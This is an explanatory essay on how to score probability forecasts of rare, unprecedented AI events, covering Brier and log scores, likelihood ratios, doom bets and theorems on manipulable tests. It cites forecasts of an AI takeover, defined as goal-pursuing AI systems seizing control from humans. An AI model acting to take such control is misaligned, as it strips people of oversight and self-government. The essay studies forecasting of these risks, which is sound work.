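# Testing forecasts of unprecedented AI events when few outcomes can be observed

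## What it means to score a forecast of something that has never happened

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, as a number between 0 (it cannot happen) and 1 (it is certain). Meteorologists have issued such forecasts for decades and can check them easily. If they give a 30% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, they can count the wet days and see whether there were about 30. People now also give probabilities for events in artificial intelligence (AI) that have never happened, such as AI systems taking control of the world away from humans. These forecasts can't be checked the same way, because there may be only one outcome, a long time from now, and perhaps nobody will live to record it.

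How far anyone can check such a forecast depends a good deal on its wording. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two partners staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the summary of their terms, MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per capita (output per person after inflation) grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. That rate is unprecedented in peacetime, but the US government publishes the figure, so the parties can look up who won. MacAskill's side comes out ahead on average if the chance of such growth is above 20%, and Moll's if it is below, because 0.2 × $240,000 equals 0.8 × $60,000. The bet therefore shows little more than which side of 20% each party's estimate is on.

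In an interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" arriving by 2028 at 50%, as The Decoder reported in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Minimal AGI, the lowest level on his scale of artificial general intelligence, is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. To pass the test he proposes, a system must complete a full suite of such tasks, and then teams of people with complete access to its workings must search for months without finding a weak point. Few forecasters offer that much detail, but two fair-minded judges could still disagree about whether the forecast was right. The test leaves open who picks the tasks and how many months are enough, and a system finished a few weeks before the deadline could not complete a months-long search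 in time.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, told a Toronto audience in November 2026 that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing goals are in control, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), the closest he came to giving a number was "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Because that forecast is conditional, nobody will be able to score it if governments slow development down. In a podcast interview about a week later, published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he described the risk as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". The headline *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover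 risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) turns this into a point estimate, which is a fair reading, although Christiano had only said which of two round numbers was nearer.

A question's resolution is the moment when it gets its answer under rules fixed in advance. The growth bet has a clear resolution, but for a takeover it is unclear who could announce the result.

### Four kinds of forecast

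Forecasts due soon are the easiest to check. The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios of AI development, helps run a yearly survey in which people predict AI test scores, company revenues and public opinion for the coming December. The group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the 2025 round ranked 413 forecasters. Their median predictions were about right on test scores, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI. The forecasters learned their results within about a year and could then try again.

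Forecasts of events decades away can eventually be checked, but too late for the results to be useful, whereas a disagreement about tomorrow's weather can be settled the next day. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 (XPT), specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) gave probabilities for short-run and long-run threats to humanity. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, above all about AI in the long run, and that four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, did not materially change either side's views.

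A unique event can happen only once, such as the creation of the first machine to meet Legg's definition. A forecast of one may resolve quickly, but it gives the forecaster a single result and no series of similar events to compare it with. Some unique events would leave nobody to score the forecast if they happened. Human extinction is the clearest example, and a takeover could come close. These categories overlap. Christiano's forecast has a near deadline, concerns a unique event, and may be unobservable if the answer is yes. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) discusses a different problem, which affects questions about what a policy would have changed. Nobody can compare the real world with one in which the government chose otherwise, because that other world never exists.

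### From a probability to a score

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives 10% to each of a hundred events and about ten of them happen, the forecaster is well calibrated at 10%. Calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts, so it can't be used to judge a single one. It is also not enough by itself, since someone who knows that it rains on 30% of days can forecast "30%" every morning and be calibrated without knowing which days are more likely to be rainy.

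Researchers use scoring rules to grade individual forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if the event does not happen and (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if it does. Some researchers double these numbers, making the worst possible score 2, but this doesn't change how forecasts rank.

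A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting their true belief. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports q. The expected Brier score is

```
E(q) = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
     = q² − 2pq + p
     = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)
```

The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared term is smallest, at zero, only when q equals p. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If the score were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the expected score would be p + q(1 − 2p), and anyone who believed the probability was below one half would do best to report zero. For rare events, that rule would remove the information people want. Propriety concerns only the expected score, so a contestant who cares only about finishing first may still gain by exaggerating.

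The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is proper too, and here higher (closer to zero) is better. A 10% forecast scores ln 0.9 = −0.105 if nothing happens and ln 0.1 = −2.303 if the event occurs. The two rules differ most for tiny probabilities:

| Forecast | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Log, no event | Log, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
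| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.105 | −2.303 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | −0.010 | −4.605 |
| 0.01% | 0.00000001 | 0.9998 | −0.0001 | −9.210 |

If the event happens, the Brier score barely separates a forecaster who gave it a one in a hundred chance from one who gave it one in ten thousand. The log score separates them widely, and it gives anyone who said zero a score of minus infinity, which no later forecast can offset. For this reason, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends log scoring for threats to human survival.

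Karger and colleagues also address an objection to proper scoring in this field. Some scholars hold that underestimating an existential risk is a much worse mistake than overestimating it, and that scores should reflect this. Karger and colleagues would keep the scores symmetrical and account for the difference in severity afterwards, when policymakers decide what to do. If officials ignore any risk below 1%, they argue, researchers should educate the officials rather than change the forecasts. That seems right, because a probability inflated for a good cause is useless to anyone who wants to weigh it against other risks.

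### When nobody is left to collect

The Brier score is proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, but the proof assumes that they are scored whatever happens. No one would be scored after extinction. If a forecaster believes the probability of extinction is p and reports q, the expected Brier score is normally p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². When only survival is scored, the first term drops out and leaves (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q is zero. A forecaster who cares only about points should therefore report 0%, whether they believe the chance of extinction is 1% or 40%. The log score has the same defect. Forecasters may still be honest for other reasons, but honesty no longer gives them the best expected score.

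Prediction markets also struggle to score forecasts of catastrophe. In *Refuge Markets*, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that nobody would be around to collect on a bet that the world will end, and proposed trading tickets to a refuge, which would keep their value until shortly before the end. If the ticket price rises when war looks likelier, it is informative even though the final payout never comes. *Bets on an Extreme Future* objects that this works only for disasters that a shelter can protect against, that leave ticket holders time to reach it, and in which the tickets are still honoured. *futarchy xrisks and near misses* identifies a problem even for well-built markets, which is that a rational bettor on catastrophe makes money only if the catastrophe occurs. Markets ordinarily shift money towards traders who have been right, but a trader who correctly saw that the risk of catastrophe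 was underpriced would lose money in every world where anyone survived to check.

A simpler approach is a bet in which the optimist pays first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Under the published terms (Caplan, 2017), the world has not ended if biological humans are still alive on the surface of the Earth. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan noted that a pessimist who turns out to be right will at least have had extra money to spend, and he announced a second taker at $250.

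Such a bet gives both sides real incentives, but it is hard to infer a probability from it. The bet between Caplan and Yudkowsky is also a thirteen-year loan, in which Caplan's $100 doubles if doom doesn't come. Doubling money in thirteen years takes a return of about 5.5% a year, so if Caplan could have earned that elsewhere after inflation, he would be taking on the risk of doom for nothing. If he could have earned only 2%, his $100 would have grown to about $129, and the bet would break even at a 35% chance of doom. The implied probability therefore ranges from zero to 35% depending on the interest rate, even if we ignore the risk that Yudkowsky can't pay. The terms are even less informative when the two sides disagree widely, because almost any odds look good to both. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, a similar prepaid bet that runs to the end of 2027, the optimist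 guessed the yearly risk of extinction at one in ten million, while Colbourn thought AGI was at most five years away and would bring doom with a probability of about 90%.

### What a single outcome can show

Suppose Christiano's "10%" for the next year is a forecast, and a hypothetical rival says 1%. If the year passes without a takeover, that doesn't prove Christiano wrong or the rival right, since both considered that the most likely result by far. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of exactly 0 or exactly 1, because any probability in between is compatible with both results.

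The outcome still favours one forecast slightly. The likelihood ratio measures by how much, dividing the probability that one forecast gave to the observed outcome by the probability that the other gave it. The rival gave 99% to a year without takeover and Christiano gave 90%, so the ratio is 0.99/0.90, or 1.1 to 1 in the rival's favour. Someone who initially found the two equally credible should now put about 52% on the rival. A takeover would have favoured Christiano by 0.10/0.01, or 10 to 1, which would be strong evidence. This imbalance is typical of rare events, so most observed outcomes provide only weak evidence about which forecast was better.

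Outcomes provide a stronger test of forecasts about likelier events. Legg gives minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. If a sceptic gives it 20%, its arrival by then would favour Legg by 2.5 to 1, and its failure to arrive would favour the sceptic by 1.6 to 1. Either result would be stronger evidence than a quiet year provides for Christiano's rival. But it would only compare the two forecasts, and both could be far from the best estimate that someone with the same information could have made.

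The difference between two forecasters' log scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between their forecasts. After the quiet year, the rival's log score is 0.095 higher than Christiano's, which is the natural logarithm of 1.1. Because likelihood ratios multiply over a run of forecasts, their logarithms add, so a lead in total log score measures accumulated evidence, provided each forecast is made with the earlier results known. For rare events, the run must be long to provide enough evidence.

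### What the past has to do with it

Collecting a run of outcomes helps test a forecast only if the outcomes bear on it. The simplest case is a stationary process, such as rolling a fair die, whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time. Christiano does not think the yearly risk is constant. He told his Toronto audience that much of the risk lies further out than the first year. His 10% for one year therefore does not imply a 27% risk over three years, which is the figure a constant yearly risk would give (1 − 0.9³). Karger and colleagues caution that even well-behaved series of data sometimes break abruptly, and suggest that a sudden surge in the abilities of quantum computers might cause such a break.

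A forecaster also needs a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate a base rate for a new one. The choice of class can determine the forecast. For example, US output per person grew by more than 15% a year in the early 1940s, when the country was arming for war. Forecasters will find a few cases of such growth if they count all the years since 1929, but none if they count only peacetime years. They cannot tell from the statistics whether an AI boom is more like a war or an ordinary expansion. For an AI takeover, people disagree about whether any reference class exists.

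Researchers have still looked for evidence in several ways. Statisticians have proved theorems about what a test can and cannot show, and seismologists fix their forecasts in advance and compare them with the earthquakes that follow. Others pool many unlikely events, replace long-term questions with short-term ones, score forecasters on how well they predict each other's forecasts, or rerun simulations until rare events happen often enough to count.

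## How many outcomes it takes to tell a good forecast of a rare event from a bad one

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 forecasters who disagreed about the dangers of AI. The worried participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, most of them superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The first figure is about 167 times the second, but waiting until 2100 may do little to show which was closer. If no catastrophe happens, the sceptics will have given that outcome a 99.88% chance and the worried group an 80% chance. The likelihood ratio is 0.9988/0.80, or about 1.25 to 1 in the sceptics' favour. An observer who began by thinking the two figures equally likely to be right would end up about 56% confident in the sceptics' figure.

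The evidence also arrives slowly. At a constant yearly risk over about 75 years, the worried group's 20% works out at 0.3% a year and the sceptics' 0.12% at less than 0.002%, so each quiet year raises the odds in the sceptics' favour by about 0.3%. Ten quiet years would move the undecided observer from 50% to 50.7% confidence in the sceptics' forecast. A catastrophe would favour the worried group by 0.20/0.0012, or 167 to 1, but there might be no survivors to use that evidence. If someone could watch independent 75-year periods under the same conditions, it would take fourteen quiet ones in a row to reach odds of 20 to 1 for the sceptics, which would make an undecided observer about 95% confident in their forecast.

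### The evidence in a single trial

Suppose an event has the same true probability p on every trial. One forecaster says p and a rival says q. If the event happens, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in the first forecaster's favour changes by ln(p/q). If it doesn't happen, the logarithm changes by ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). Weighting each change by its probability gives the average evidence per trial:

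```
D(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))
```

Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so on average the evidence favours the true forecast. It is also the average gap between the two forecasters' log scores. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat of evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

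If the true rate is 1% and the rival says 3%, the calculation is:

```
D = 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.03) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.97)
  = −0.0110 + 0.0202
  = 0.0092 nats
```

Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln 20, or about 3 nats, so reaching them takes roughly 325 trials. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, explains that the same divergence applies to betting. If a gambler knows the true probability and always stakes the fraction of their money that maximizes long-run growth, the expected logarithmic growth per bet equals the divergence between the true probability and the bookmaker's odds. Against a bookmaker who prices the event at 3%, the gambler's money would typically grow by about 0.9% a bet and reach 20 times its starting value after about 325 bets.

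The figure of 325 is an average, and individual tests vary a lot. A trial without the event raises the odds for the 1% forecast by only 2%, so it takes about 54 such trials to cancel one event, which favours the rival by 3 to 1. In 325 trials, the event should happen about three times. If it happens three times or fewer, which has a 59% chance, the odds for the true forecast are above 20 to 1. If it happens six times or more, which has an 11% chance, the evidence favours the rival. The test needs about 476 trials to have an 80% chance of reaching 20 to 1.

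| True rate | Rival's forecast | Nats per trial | Trials for 20 to 1, on average | Events expected in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 0.0216 | 139 | 97 |
| 1% | 2% | 0.0031 | 960 | 10 |
| 1% | 3% | 0.0092 | 325 | 3 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.00090 | 3,300 | 3 |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.000090 | 33,200 | 3 |

Telling a good forecast from one that is wrong by a factor of three takes about three occurrences of the event, however rare it is, but the number of trials needed grows tenfold each time the event becomes ten times rarer. Researchers therefore need a pool of trials large enough for the event to happen a few times. This is feasible for earthquakes but not for an AI takeover, because a test that required three takeovers would come too late to be useful. The trials must also be independent, because related outcomes provide less information than the same number of independent ones.

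### Luck in forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments mostly ask about events far more common than disasters, and even there luck can affect who scores better after many questions. MacKay considers a case where every question has a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.25 on each question, whatever the outcome. A rival whose forecasts are all off by 10 percentage points does worse by only 0.01 per question on average, while luck moves the rival's score by about 0.1 on a single question. The rival has a 16% chance of beating the perfect forecaster over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400.

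MacKay used rough calculations to win a forecasting contest on the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup, beating a head of department who had been submitting bookmakers' odds. MacKay attributes the win to luck. The margin was 0.002 in average Brier score, a tenth of what MacKay considers good evidence that the winner is the best forecaster.

A simulation in *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, gives similar results for questions with a range of probabilities. Over 50 questions, a forecaster who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average still beat a perfect one about 24% of the time. Over 100 questions, a standard significance test detected even a fairly large gap in skill less than half the time. *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*, by the AI forecasting company FutureSearch, puts the number of hard questions needed to tell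 a good forecaster from a great one at more than 1,000. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, the company's researchers Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) tried to make such large numbers feasible by having AI agents with web access write 1,499 questions and resolve them a few months later.

Luck plays a larger part when there are many entrants. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated 100-question tournaments with 300 entrants, whose typical errors ranged evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. In a direct contest, an entrant with a typical error of 10 points beat one with a typical error of 15 points 78% of the time. But the overall winner was most likely to be around the hundredth most accurate entrant, and the most accurate one never won. The best entrants made nearly the same forecasts and got nearly the same score,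 while a few of the many weaker ones happened to err toward what occurred.

This result depends on having some nearly perfect forecasters in the field and on entrants making independent errors, which Aldous considers unrealistic. Aldous still thinks it calls for some scrutiny of picking superforecasters by their tournament results. But earlier research found that people selected this way stayed accurate across hundreds of later questions, which would be surprising if they had only been lucky.

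### When nearly every box is empty

Seismologists divide a region into thousands of small boxes, or bins, and forecast the probability of at least one earthquake in each over a fixed period. Nearly all the bins stay empty. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues studied artificial data of this kind in *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules* (2021). Because they set the true probabilities, they could calculate how often each scoring rule would identify the right forecast.

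In Serafini and colleagues' simplest design, every bin has the same probability, and the two forecasts are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 3,000. They put a confidence interval around the difference in average score. If the whole interval lies on one side of zero, they prefer the forecast with the better average score. Otherwise they express no preference. The table gives the chance of choosing the right forecast. The 10,000-bin row is their result, and the other rows repeat their calculation for different numbers of bins.

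| Bins | Brier, truth 1 in 1,000 | Log, truth 1 in 1,000 | Brier, truth 1 in 3,000 | Log, truth 1 in 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 13% | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 21% | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| 20,000 | 36% | 53% | 50% | 35% |

Most of the remaining cases end with no preference. With 10,000 bins and a true rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of preferring the wrong forecast is 0.05% under either score. Preferring the higher forecast takes 12 earthquakes with the log score and 13 with the Brier score, which explains the gap between 30% and 21%. With 5,000 bins, even a record with no earthquakes isn't enough to prefer the lower forecast, because the confidence interval still includes true rates closer to 1 in 1,000.

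These chances look poor compared with the likelihood-ratio calculation. Ten earthquakes in 10,000 bins favour the 1-in-1,000 forecast by about 75 to 1, yet Serafini and colleagues' procedure favours neither forecast. The likelihood ratio compares only the two forecasts, as if one of them had to be right. The confidence interval allows for any true rate, and ten earthquakes are compatible with a true rate of 1 in 2,000, which is closer to the lower forecast. Nobody expects the chance of an AI catastrophe to be exactly 20% or 0.12%, so it is usually more useful to ask which forecast is closer, though answering that takes more data.

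Serafini and colleagues also ran a more realistic version, treating a real five-year forecast for Italy as the truth, with a different probability in each of 8,993 bins. They found that a common shortcut gives unreliable confidence intervals for the Brier score, because it assumes that the average score difference follows a bell curve, whereas the simulated differences fell into separate clumps.

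### A betting score that rewards saying zero

The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), which tests earthquake forecasts against later earthquakes, has also ranked forecasts with a parimutuel gambling score, which works like a betting pool. In each bin, forecasters gain at the expense of the others if they gave the actual outcome a higher probability than average. The score was attractive because forecasters could skip some bins and researchers did not have to choose a reference model.

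If a forecaster says q and the average of all the forecasts is m, the payoff is q/m − 1 when an earthquake occurs and (1 − q)/(1 − m) − 1 when none does. With a true probability of p, the expected payoff is:

```
(q − m)(p − m) / (m(1 − m))
```

When the average forecast is too high, p − m is negative, so a forecaster gains by forecasting below the average, even below the true probability. Suppose the true probability of an earthquake is 0.1% and three forecasters say 0%, 0.1% and 0.4%. Their average is 0.167%. The expected payoff per bin is 0.00067 for the forecaster who said 0%, 0.00027 for the one who was exactly right, and −0.00093 for the one who said 0.4%.

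Serafini and colleagues proved that the score is improper whenever three or more forecasts compete. With two, it is proper and on average ranks them as the Brier score does. But the bias returns if researchers rank several forecasts by scoring each against a shared reference forecast. With a reference of 0.5% in the 10,000-bin design, the score almost never picked the 1-in-1,000 forecast when that forecast was true, and picked the wrong one 33% of the time. Organisers of AI forecasting contests could make the same mistake if they used a similar formula to pay people for beating the crowd's average probability.

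### The forecaster's dilemma

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show in *Forecaster's Dilemma* why asking who predicted a disaster after it happens, as people tend to do, is a bad way to find good forecasters. If only the disasters count, always predicting disaster becomes a worthwhile strategy. For a yes-or-no event given probability q, the Brier score in those cases is (1 − q)², which is best at q = 100%. Extinction forecasts have the opposite problem, because they can be scored only if humanity survives, so the forecast that scores best is 0%.

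This kind of judgement can have serious consequences for forecasters. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over the lack of a warning before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

Lerch and colleagues illustrate the problem with 10,000 simulated values of a quantity that follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A third of its variance is predictable. An informed forecaster knows the predictable part, and an uninformed one always forecasts the overall bell curve. An "extremist" has the same information as the informed forecaster but adds 2.5 to every forecast. The scores below are penalties, so lower is better.

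| Forecaster | Log penalty, all cases | Log penalty, highest 5% of outcomes only | Weighted proper score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 1.22 | 2.30 | 0.164 |
| Uninformed | 1.42 | 3.03 | 0.204 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 | 2.205 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster over all cases but the best on the highest 5%. This reversal happens when the outcome is hard to predict. If the predictable part of the outcome is large enough, the informed forecaster is also the best on the extreme cases.

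Lerch and colleagues found the same effect in four models' forecasts of US growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. The model that did best over the whole period looked poor when judged only on the most extreme tenth or so of the quarters. On those quarters, all four models appeared to predict inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter, which is hard to believe.

The remedy is to score every case, but in more detail in the part of the range that matters. The weighted proper score in the table, known as the censored likelihood score, does this with a threshold. When the outcome is above the threshold, it applies the log score to the forecast as usual. When the outcome is below, it scores only the probability the forecaster gave to staying below. It therefore penalizes the extremist for every false alarm, and the informed forecaster ranks first again.

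Weighting helps when forecasters predict a quantity, such as the number of deaths in a pandemic, but not when they answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an AI takeover happens by 2100. For a yes-or-no question, the censored likelihood score of a forecast probability q is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. This is the ordinary log score with its sign reversed.

Weighting scores toward extreme events does not make up for a lack of them either. If one of two forecasts is exactly right, the Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that a likelihood-ratio test detects it at least as often as any other test with the same false-alarm rate. The difference in total log score is the logarithm of that ratio, so the unweighted log score is already close to the best available. In Lerch and colleagues' experiments, the weighted scores often did worse. When they set the threshold so high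 that none of the 100 observations exceeded it, the forecast with the lower probability of extremes got the better score, even if extremes were more likely than it implied. In the same way, forecasters who give a rare catastrophe a lower probability score better in every year without one, whether or not they are right.

An employer who wants honest warnings can build the asymmetry into a forecaster's pay and still keep the rule proper. MacKay describes a scheme for earthquakes that pays 1 − q in every period, where q is the forecast probability, and adds ln q if an earthquake occurs. Since ln q is negative, this second term is a fine. If the probability of an earthquake is p, the expected pay is p ln q + 1 − q, which is highest at q = p. A forecaster who raises the forecast from one in a million to one in ten gives up almost a tenth of the usual payment, but cuts the fine from 13.8 to 2.3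 if an earthquake occurs. A forecaster can't earn much by always predicting disaster, because the payment in every period shrinks as the forecast rises.

### Brier or log for small probabilities

When a rare event occurs, a forecaster who gave it a 0.01% chance scores 0.0197 worse than one who gave it 1% under the Brier score, and 4.6 worse under the log score. The 0.01% forecaster scores slightly better in each trial where the event does not occur, and needs 197 such trials to make up the loss under the Brier score and 463 under the log score.

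The Brier and log scores can therefore rank the two forecasts differently, even with unlimited data. The 0.01% forecast gets a better average Brier score whenever the true rate is below about 0.5%, but a better average log score only when the true rate is below about 0.22%. If the true rate is 0.3%, the 1% forecast is too high by a factor of about three and the 0.01% forecast is too low by a factor of 30. The Brier score still ranks the 0.01% forecast first because it measures error in percentage points.

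Jewson (2004) argues in *The problem with the Brier score* that meteorologists should stop using the score because it can favor the worse forecast of a rare event. If an event has a true probability of 1 in 1,000, a forecast of zero gets a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 1 in 400. Jewson regards the zero as a failure and the 1 in 400 as a reasonable attempt. In Serafini and colleagues' Italian example, a forecast that was a thousand times too low in every bin had a better expected Brier score than one that was four times too high, while the log score favored the higher forecast.

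Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, proves that when two forecasts miss the truth by the same amount in opposite directions, the one closer to 50% gets the better expected log score. If the true rate is 1%, a forecast of 0.5% loses about twice as much expected log score, relative to a forecast of 1%, as a forecast of 1.5% does, while the two have the same expected Brier score. For catastrophes this asymmetry seems useful, since it discourages people from dismissing a risk without good evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) also recommends the log score for anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities.

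The Brier score also hides skill at rare events when organisers average scores for rare and common events together. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a hypothetical set of 50 questions about events with a 50% base rate and 50 about events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts all the rare events perfectly, but only gives the base rate for the others, scores 0.125. One who gives the base rate for the rare events, but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the other questions, scores about 0.10 and appears better. Organisers can avoid this by reporting scores for the rare questions separately.

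The best argument for the Brier score is that its penalty for a single outcome can't exceed 1, which limits the damage from mistakes in the record. A human expert who checked 100 answers from Bosse and colleagues' system found one "yes" that should have been a "no". Suppose the people resolving questions wrongly record 1% of non-events as having happened. An event with a true probability of 0.01% would then appear in the records about 1% of the time, and a forecaster who said 1% would get a better average log score than one who gave the true figure. The Brier score would also favor the 1% forecast, but by a much smaller margin.

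Bounded scores also make it easier to check results as they come in. An ordinary confidence interval assumes that researchers fixed the sample size beforehand, so checking every year and stopping at the first significant result produces too many false alarms. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* provides intervals that stay valid however often people check. Its main theorems apply to bounded scores, and it gives separate methods for unbounded ones.

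On balance, the log score is the better choice for forecasts of rare catastrophes if organisers carefully check every recorded event. They can also set a minimum forecast, such as 0.01%, so that nobody scores minus infinity. But they then can't distinguish a forecaster who believes the probability is one in ten thousand from one who believes it is one in a million. Even if the true probability were one in ten thousand, 33,000 independent trials would usually produce only a few events.

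## Whether any test can expose a forecaster who knows nothing

The calculations so far assume that forecasters report what they believe. But someone who knows nothing about a subject might choose forecasts simply to pass the test. In economists' usual description of this problem, Bob claims to know the probabilities behind a series of events, such as whether it rains each day, and announces a forecast before each one. Alice doesn't know the probabilities and wants to find out whether Bob does. She announces her test in advance, so Bob can plan around it. To be fair to real experts, the test must give anyone who forecasts the true probabilities a high chance of passing, say 95%.

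Most tests of forecasts follow the prequential principle, which the statistician Philip Dawid proposed in 1984. Under this principle, Alice judges Bob only by the forecasts he made and the outcomes that followed, and ignores what he would have forecast if events had gone differently. Calibration checks and total Brier or log scores all follow it. Alice usually has to follow it too, because few forecasters say what they would have predicted in other circumstances, but doing so makes it possible for Bob to cheat.

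### Passing a calibration test

Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, give a simple example. Suppose Alice checks only that Bob's average forecast is close to the share of rainy days. Bob keeps a running total of his forecasts minus the number of rainy days. He forecasts a 100% chance of rain when the total is below zero, 0% when it is above zero, and 50% when it is zero. Whatever the weather does, the total stays within half a day of zero. After 100 days, his average forecast is therefore within half a percentage point of the share of rainy days.

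A calibration test is stricter, because Bob's forecasts must match the weather at each percentage he uses, not only on average. No fixed rule can guarantee that he passes, since it might rain whenever the rule gives a forecast below 50% and stay dry otherwise. In 1998, however, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that Bob can pass the test on every possible sequence of wet and dry days if he picks his forecasts partly at random.

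Bob can do this by keeping a separate record, for each whole percentage, of how often it rained on the days he announced it. If any percentage has matched the weather so far, he announces that one. Otherwise every percentage has been too low or too high. Since 0% can't have been too high and 100% can't have been too low, there must be two neighbours somewhere, such as 40% and 41%, where the lower has been too low and the higher too high. Bob picks one of them at random, with odds that depend on how far off each has been. Rain makes the record worse if he picked 40% and better if he picked 41%, and a dry day does the reverse. With the right odds, the two effects nearly cancel on average, whatever the weather. In the long run Bob is calibrated apart from a small error, which he can shrink by using finer percentages.

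### Why randomising works on almost any test

A series of theorems shows that looking for a better test does little to help Alice. Sandroni proved in 2003 that Bob can pass any fair test that ends after a fixed number of periods. Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to "future-independent" tests, which can reject Bob at any time as long as the decision doesn't depend on what he would forecast for later periods. Shmaya's *Many inspections are manipulable* (2008) covers tests that give a verdict only after an infinite record. Its theorem applies to all "Borel" tests, a mathematical class that includes practically any test of this kind that someone could write down explicitly.

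A small example shows why randomising works. Suppose the outcome is a number from 1 to 10, and Alice rejects a forecast if its least likely number comes up. The test is fair to a true expert, who passes at least 90% of the time because the least likely of ten numbers can't have a probability above 10%. Bob, who knows nothing, secretly picks a number at random and announces a forecast that makes it slightly less likely than the others. Whatever number comes up, there is only a 10% chance that he picked it, so he also passes 90% of the time. If he always announced the same forecast, he would fail whenever its least likely number came up.

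The general proof treats the test as a game between Bob and Nature, which chooses the outcomes. If Nature had to reveal its method first, including any randomising, Bob could work out the resulting probabilities and announce them. He would then be a true expert, and he would have a 95% chance of passing because Alice's test gives every possible expert that chance. By the minimax theorem of game theory, a player who can randomise does about as well moving first as moving second, under certain technical conditions. Bob therefore has a random strategy that passes with a chance of nearly 95%, even if he knows nothing about Nature's method.

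Heavier penalties don't help either. Suppose Alice pays Bob $1,000 for his forecasts but fines him $15,000 if he fails her test, which rejects true experts 5% of the time. A true expert expects to pay $750 in fines, so he accepts the deal. But an ignorant Bob can keep his expected fine close to $750 whatever happens, so he can accept it too.

### When the order of outcomes does not matter

Nature can do anything in these theorems, so Alice might hope to do better by assuming something about the process. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) studies exchangeable processes, in which the order of outcomes doesn't affect their probability. For example, two wet days followed by a dry one are as likely as a dry day followed by two wet ones. Bruno de Finetti proved that an infinite exchangeable process behaves as if Nature drew a coin's bias once from some distribution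 and then tossed that coin forever. Bob claims to know the distribution.

Bob can still pass a finite test if Alice assumes exchangeability and requires his forecasts to fit some exchangeable process. The minimax argument still applies because a random mixture of exchangeable processes is itself exchangeable, so Bob always has a permitted response to whatever Nature does. Bob can also pass a test with infinite data if Alice assumes nothing about the process, as Shmaya had shown. But with both exchangeability and infinite data, Sandroni and Shmaya construct a test that a true expert passes with probability 1 and that Bob can't be sure of passing, whatever strategy he uses.

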